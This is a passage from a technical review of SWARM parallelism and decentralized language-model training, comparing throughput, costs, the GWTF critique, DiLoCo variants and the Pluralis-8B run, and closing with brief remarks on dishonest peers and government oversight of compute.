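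| 4 layers, width 12,288 (GPT-3's width) | 168.3 / 186.7 | 164.5 / 218.4 | 163.3 / 216.1 | 272.7 / 272.7 |
| 4 layers, width 4,096 | 44.2 / 48.2 | 40.1 / 108.8 | 40.8 / 105.5 | 33.8 / 33.8 |
| The developers' own model, 48 layers with sharing | 432.2 / 452.9 | 420.0 / 602.1 | 408.5 / 569.2 | 372.0 / 372.0 |

With no added delay, SWARM takes 3 to 10% longer than the faster of the two ordinary pipelines. With the delay, it takes 14 to 54% less time than 1F1B. The delay slows SWARM by only 5 to 11%, because its peers can process other queued microbatches while they wait.

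Offloading is a stronger competitor. It is the fastest system in two of the three configurations, including the model the developers chose for their own large run. Network delay does not affect its forward and backward passes, which stay within one machine. But it spends longer averaging gradients, because each machine must average them for the whole model rather than one stage. On the developers' own model, with network delay, averaging took 4.8 minutes with offloading and 1.0 minutes with SWARM. SWARM would therefore be faster overall only with batches of fewer than about 300 sequences, or about 1,400 for the four-layer model of width 4,096.

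SWARM clearly beats offloading only at GPT-3's width, where copying parameters to the GPU takes a long time. Offloading four layers of that width also needed 190 GB of system memory at peak, so the developers had to double the 128 GB in each machine. If memory use grew in proportion to the number of layers, all 96 layers of GPT-3 would need about 4.5 terabytes per machine. The case for SWARM is therefore strongest for models too large to offload. It is weaker for the developers' own 48-layer model, which shares parameters between layers and so has only about a billion to store. For reliable, identical machines, the developers recommend standard methods.

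### The "Go With The Flow" critique

Blagoev, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Go With The Flow*, argue that SWARM wastes much of the computing power that volunteers offer. They also object that it chooses each peer greedily, without considering the rest of the route. Suppose a microbatch can reach peer P in 1 second or peer Q in 2, but the next transfer takes 10 seconds from P and 2 from Q. A greedy choice sends the microbatch through P, which takes 11 seconds in total, although the route through Q takes only 4.

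In SWARM's pseudocode, each peer returns its output to the trainer, which sends it to the next peer, so the choice of P or Q doesn't affect how long the next transfer takes. But the developers also describe peers that send their outputs directly to the next stage, and the objection holds for such a system.

Blagoev and colleagues also point out that SWARM assumes peers have equal memory. It cuts the model into equal stages, and its routing rule considers a peer's speed but not how many microbatches fit in its memory. Their own system, GWTF, gives every peer a capacity in microbatches and treats routing as a flow problem, where the goal is to send as many microbatches as possible through the network at the lowest cost. The cost of a link combines the computation time of the peers at both ends, the network delay and the transfer time. Finding the lowest-cost set of routes would require global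 knowledge, so peers instead make local swaps that lower the highest link cost. For example, if two links cost 3 and 8 and a swap would make both cost 6, the peers accept it, even though the total rises from 11 to 12. Peers also accept some swaps that raise the cost, to avoid getting stuck in a mediocre arrangement.

To compare the systems, the group simulated 18 peers on five A4000 GPUs. They used a small LLaMA-like model of width 1,024 in six stages and limited the links to between 50 and 500 Mb/s. They then divided the bandwidth by 32 to imitate a model with larger activations. These are the average minutes per microbatch, with standard deviations:

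| Peers' memory | Chance of leaving or joining per iteration | SWARM | GWTF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0% | 0.53 ± 0.13 | 0.58 ± 0.16 |
| Equal | 10% | 1.26 ± 0.87 | 1.01 ± 0.37 |
| Equal | 20% | 1.76 ± 1.3 | 1.17 ± 0.43 |
| Mixed | 0% | 1.59 ± 0.21 | 1.15 ± 0.44 |
| Mixed | 10% | 4.53 ± 4.08 | 2.45 ± 0.93 |
| Mixed | 20% | 5.36 ± 3.56 | 3.47 ± 2.06 |

The headline reduction of up to 45% comes from the test with mixed memory and 10% churn. If the 25 measurements behind each average are independent, that gap is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance, but its true size could be much smaller or larger. With mixed memory and no churn, GWTF saves 28%. This result is steadier, and it supports the criticism about memory and routing because there were no crashes to recover from. With equal memory and no churn, SWARM is slightly faster, but GWTF took 46% less time when that test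 was repeated with a GPT-like model. Blagoev and colleagues suggest that the GPT-like model has more activation traffic, which is hard to reconcile with the two models having the same width and number of layers.

Sources disagree most about what happens when a peer crashes after the forward pass but before the gradient reaches it. According to Blagoev and colleagues, SWARM must then send the microbatch through the whole pipeline again, whereas GWTF replaces only the missing peer. But *SWARM Parallelism* states in an appendix that a sender can resend activations or gradients to another peer in the same stage, because that peer has identical weights.

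A replacement peer also needs the inputs that the stage received in the forward pass. In the older code of Learning@home, from which Hivemind grew, a backward request contains both these inputs and the gradients. If SWARM kept that format, a replacement could recompute its own stage and continue. Activation checkpointing requires this recomputation even when no peer crashes. The developers' account is plausible, but their pseudocode covers only the forward pass. The simulation by Blagoev and colleagues doesn't resolve the question, because the version of SWARM they tested restarts the pipeline after a backward-pass timeout. Recomputation also seems to explain little of their largest result. With mixed memory and 10% churn, GWTF reduced wasted GPU time from 0.33 to 0.10 minutes, while the time per microbatch fell by about two minutes. Most of that reduction probably came from shorter transfers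 and less waiting.

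## What the training runs showed, from 2023 to 2026

### The 400-GPU run

In the largest test in *SWARM Parallelism*, the developers trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 preemptible T4 GPUs, one per machine. The model has three stages, each with a single Transformer layer of width 4,096 that the data passes through 16 times. It therefore needs as much computation as a 13-billion-parameter model but stores only 1.01 billion parameters. About 600 million of these are in the three layers, and most of the rest are in the vocabulary tables in the first and last stages.

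For comparison, the developers trained on 128 A100s with ordinary data parallelism and offloading. Both runs used the Pile, a large public collection of text, and had similar learning curves. The similarity is good evidence that routing around departed peers, compressing activations to 8 bits and delaying updates together do no visible harm, even over weeks of training. The curves do not show the relative cost of the two fleets.

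It is less clear how many T4s were running at once. In a separate half-hour test, throughput grew almost linearly as the number of T4s rose from 8 to 128, which the developers describe as the most preemptible machines they could reliably keep for long. The figure of 400 may therefore be the fleet's nominal size. The training run also used only one type of GPU, so it tested churn but not unequal hardware.

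### Throughput with and without shared layers

To test unequal hardware, the developers measured how fast the pipeline processed randomly generated samples on the 400 T4s, then on 56 A100s, then on both fleets together. For each separate fleet, they also estimated the best-case speed with an infinitely fast network by running one stage three times on a single server and multiplying the result by the number of machines. The table gives the speeds in samples per second.

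| Fleet | Shared layers, actual | Shared layers, best case | Ordinary layers, actual | Ordinary layers, best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T4s | 17.6 | 19.2 | 8.8 | 19.3 |
| A100s | 16.9 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 25.1 |
| Both | 27.3 | not estimated | 13.4 | not estimated |

With shared layers, the combined fleet processed 27.3 samples per second, about a fifth less than the two fleets' separate speeds added together (34.5). This showed that SWARM can use fast and slow GPUs at once. But the samples were random, so the experiment could not show whether a model learns normally on a mixed fleet.

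Throughput roughly halves when the model uses ordinary layers, which don't share parameters. The T4s fall from 92% of their best case to 46%, and the A100s from 66% to 32%. The best case hardly changes because computation and traffic between stages stay the same. The slowdown comes from averaging, since a stage with 16 different layers has about 3.2 billion gradients to average instead of 200 million. The developers' claim that SWARM performs well "regardless of the architecture specifics" is hard to reconcile with these figures. Few large language models share layers this way, so the results for ordinary layers better indicate the throughput most users would get.

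The abstract describes the network as "less than 200Mb/s", but a T4 needs 318 Mb/s of upload and 398 Mb/s of download to stay fully busy. If traffic rises in proportion to the work done, 200 Mb/s of download supports only about half of full speed, so the 92% result does not apply to a 200 Mb/s network.

Long-distance links were also largely untested. In the comparison with GPipe and offloading, the machines sat in the same rack, and a software setting added the 100-millisecond delay. Real connections between continents also lose data and vary in speed.

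### Where the savings came from

The developers estimated costs by training ALBERT-large on WikiText-103 until its loss reached 1.5, at public cloud prices.

| Setup | Hours | Cost per hour | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 reliable V100s, ordinary data parallelism | 175.4 | $7.83 | $1,374 |
| 8 preemptible V100s, SWARM | 192.6 | $5.38 | $1,037 |
| 32 preemptible T4s, SWARM | 140.8 | $3.54 | $498 |

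Switching to preemptible V100s saved $337, although training took 10% longer. Switching from those to T4s saved another $539, so most of the saving came from the cheaper type of GPU. ALBERT-large is small enough to fit on a single T4, and the group had already trained it on preemptible instances with *Moshpit SGD*, without splitting the model. The test includes no data-parallel run on T4s, so it shows that cheap GPUs save money but not that SWARM is needed to use them.

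### Averaging less often

Because throughput halved with ordinary layers, averaging was the obvious thing to improve. DiLoCo, which appeared in the same year as SWARM, had already made averaging less frequent in data-parallel training. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it alone for H steps. The sites then average the changes in their parameters, and a second optimizer applies that average to the shared model. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) explains that each copy should ideally train on machines in one place with fast links between them. According to Senghaas and colleagues, DiLoCo with H = 500 matched ordinary data parallelism with 500 times less communication.

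The best-known result of this approach is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that contributors on several continents trained together in 2024. According to Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, its sites synchronized only once every 38 minutes. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), even Streaming DiLoCo, a later version of the approach that communicates in the background, keeps all sites in step, so one slow or failed site can hold up the rest.

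DiLoCo-SWARM uses DiLoCo's averaging among the peers in each SWARM stage. Senghaas and colleagues tested it with a 180-million-parameter model in two stages of four peers each. Averaging every 50 steps gave a perplexity of 30.15, compared with 30.22 for SWARM with averaging at every step.

This match is hard to interpret. When the peers averaged every 10 steps, perplexity fell to 27.95, well below the result for averaging at every step. Averaging less often should not by itself improve a model, so either DiLoCo's second optimizer helps or the baseline was poorly tuned. The result at 50 steps probably combines a gain from the optimizer with a loss from averaging less often. At 200 steps, perplexity was 31.27.

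Total traffic also fell only slightly, because gradient averaging accounts for 8% of it in a model this small. Senghaas and colleagues calculate that the share would be 84% for GPT-3 if it were still split into two stages, so the same change would remove about four fifths of the traffic. On ordinary GPUs, GPT-3 would need far more stages, and each extra stage adds a boundary for activations to cross but no more gradients to average. With 32 stages and still four peers in each, averaging would account for only about 14% of GPT-3's traffic.

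These experiments used eight H100 GPUs in one machine. Senghaas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown that the method works over slow links with unreliable peers.

Borzunov, Dettmers and Ryabinin, who developed SWARM, also applied the idea of pooling machines to models that were already trained. With other colleagues, they built Petals (2023), which lets people run and fine-tune a large language model together over the internet.

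### Pluralis-8B

In the closest large successor to the 2023 run, Pluralis Research and outside contributors used Agora to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of educational web text between 14 May and 23 June 2026. Avraham and colleagues call SWARM the scheme closest to Agora's. Agora routes microbatches in much the same way as SWARM, but adds Pluralis's subspace compression and changes how peers average, where the backward pass goes and who decides which peer serves which stage.

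**Averaging weights instead of gradients.** In an earlier run, Node0 (2025), Pluralis still averaged gradients at every step. It reduced their volume with PowerSGD, which approximates a large table of gradients by the product of two thin ones. For a 5,120 by 5,120 table, two thin tables with 64 columns each would contain 40 times fewer numbers. But all peers had to finish the exchange before any could take the next step, and on home connections with long delays, this wait mattered more than the volume.

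Gradients vary too sharply between steps for old ones to be of much use, but weights change slowly enough that a slightly outdated average still helps. In Agora, each peer therefore updates its own copy of the stage using its own gradients, and every 20 steps the peers in a stage average 5% of their weights in the background. They average a different 5% each time, so each weight is averaged once every 400 steps. The total volume of data is close to DiLoCo's with H = 500, but it is sent in smaller portions. For one layer, a round involves about 0.5 Gbit of weights instead of 10 Gbit.

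Training continues during a round, so simply overwriting the weights with the average would erase recent progress. Agora instead adds the difference between the average and the value the peer originally sent:

new weight = current weight + (average − weight sent)

Suppose a peer sends a weight of 1.00 and the average is 1.10, but local training has moved the weight to 1.03 by the time the average arrives. Overwriting the weight with 1.10 would lose the local change of 0.03. The rule adds that change to the average, which gives 1.13.

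In this design, peers in the same stage no longer hold identical weights, so training loses SWARM's equivalence to ordinary training. *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025) reports that a version of SWARM with local updates and periodic averaging was unstable even at a lower learning rate, a less encouraging result than that of Zuo and colleagues. With a modified optimizer, this version was stable and learned better than synchronous SWARM. In the Pluralis-8B run, the copies of a stage drifted apart slightly more than their average moved, and Avraham and colleagues suggest that averaging every 10 steps might have been better.

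**Returning to the same peer.** As in SWARM, peers recompute a microbatch's activations when the gradient arrives. But weights now differ between peers in a stage, so another peer would recompute slightly different activations and produce the wrong gradient. Trainers therefore send the backward pass to the peer that ran the forward pass, or to another if that peer is unavailable. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing the peer again for the backward pass raised the loss by about 0.4 after 8,000 steps, which corresponds to about 50% higher perplexity.

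SWARM's peers choose their own stages by comparing queue lengths. In Agora, a central server called the Authorizer checks each newcomer's hardware, connection and software, then assigns it to a stage that needs more capacity. It also limits how many peers may join at once, because each arrival forces the distributed hash table (DHT) to reorganize. Even so, DHT operations on Pluralis's own machines became nine to ten times slower when outside contributors first joined. The Authorizer spread contributors almost evenly across the five stages open to them, with each stage having between 19.5% and 20.4% of them over the run.

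Newcomers also had to catch up because they usually started from an outdated checkpoint. For 400 steps they only received averaged weights, and for another 100 they processed data without contributing to the average. At about 50 seconds per step, this took roughly seven hours. Based on the number of arrivals and the usual fleet size, the average stay was about three days, so newcomers spent around a tenth of their stay catching up.

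### How open the run was

Over the whole run, 330 contributor machines took part. They joined 669 times and left 607 times in total, as some left and came back. Pluralis allowed at most 60 contributors at a time, and the run stayed at that limit for five weeks. Requests to join came from 612 internet addresses, of which 208 were admitted at least once.

Most contributors used consumer graphics cards, but their machines were probably not typical home computers. The median machine had 504 GB of RAM and a download speed of 703 Mb/s. Each machine needed at least 24 GB of GPU memory and 80 GB of RAM, which excluded most of the volunteers' computers that Ryabinin and Gusev had in mind in 2020.

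Pluralis alone ran the first and last stages, which contained 12 of the model's 32 layers and the vocabulary tables. These two stages had 30% of the fleet's theoretical computing power. Pluralis also kept four machines in each of the other five stages. In total, it ran 44 machines, and contributors ran about 60. Only Pluralis's machines computed the averages, because if a contributor left while averaging its portion, every peer in the stage would miss that portion.

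### How efficient it was, and how well the model learned

The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Avraham and colleagues divide this by the GPUs' combined theoretical speed and get 4.2 tokens per trillion operations of capacity. That is 63% of the figure for Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, on a cluster of H100s. The measure doesn't include money or electricity, so it doesn't show which way of training is cheaper.

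Some of the shortfall was deliberate, because Pluralis gave the middle stages more capacity than they needed so that machines leaving would not slow the pipeline. The GPUs in those stages were busy only 42 to 50% of the time. The last stage was the bottleneck. Pluralis could have added machines there, but more copies of the stage would have drifted further apart, and it judged that the slower learning would outweigh the extra speed.

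The final training loss was 2.41. Avraham and colleagues compare the run with a reference model trained on a reliable cluster for 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The reference had a slightly lower loss. It used the same subspace compression and the same kind of sparse averaging, so the small gap measures only the harm done by churn, unequal machines and failed exchanges. The comparison cannot show how much better the model would have been without compression and with full averaging, which matters because Janson and colleagues found that subspace compression harmed smaller models.

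The final loss of 2.41 also comes from a run that stopped before its training schedule ended. Pluralis had set the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to decline over 154,900 steps, enough to process the whole dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens. It was still above 60% of its peak when the run stopped. Models usually improve as the learning rate approaches zero, so this setup could probably have reached a lower loss by finishing the schedule.

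When many contributors left the run at once around step 40,000, the loss rose briefly but recovered within a few thousand steps without intervention. To find how many averaging failures training could tolerate, Avraham and colleagues deliberately caused them while training a 1-billion-parameter model. Learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of peers completed their averaging rounds, and it recovered after the faulty peers were gone. In Agora, a peer therefore shuts itself down if it fails two of its last three rounds.

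INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are similar in size, so by mid-2026 both DiLoCo and the SWARM approach had worked at around 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo suits training across a few well-equipped sites. The SWARM approach can use machines too small to hold the whole model, but it needs the mechanisms that Agora added.

### Dishonest peers and government oversight

Agora's admission checks cannot guarantee that a peer returns honest results. In *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), SWARM's trainers also compare each peer's activations and gradients with a running average for its stage and ban peers that repeatedly deviate. The team tested this method on models of up to 4 billion parameters with up to 176 peers, but it relies on honest first and last stages and an honest majority in every other stage.

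Training of this kind also matters to governments that want to monitor or stop large AI projects, since scattered machines are harder to find than a big data centre. Kryś and colleagues warn that a run without a central operator might have no obvious off switch, and that developers could split a run across providers to avoid rules based on the amount of computation. They still expect companies with the most chips to stay ahead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that if distributed training keeps growing, authorities could within a decade lose the ability to detect the largest runs. Pluralis-8B took only 3.08 × 10²² operations, about 1/325 of the 10²⁵ above which the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Pluralis could also have stopped the run at any time by switching off its first or last stage. But Avraham and colleagues want a later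 version to work without central coordination, which would make it much harder to stop.
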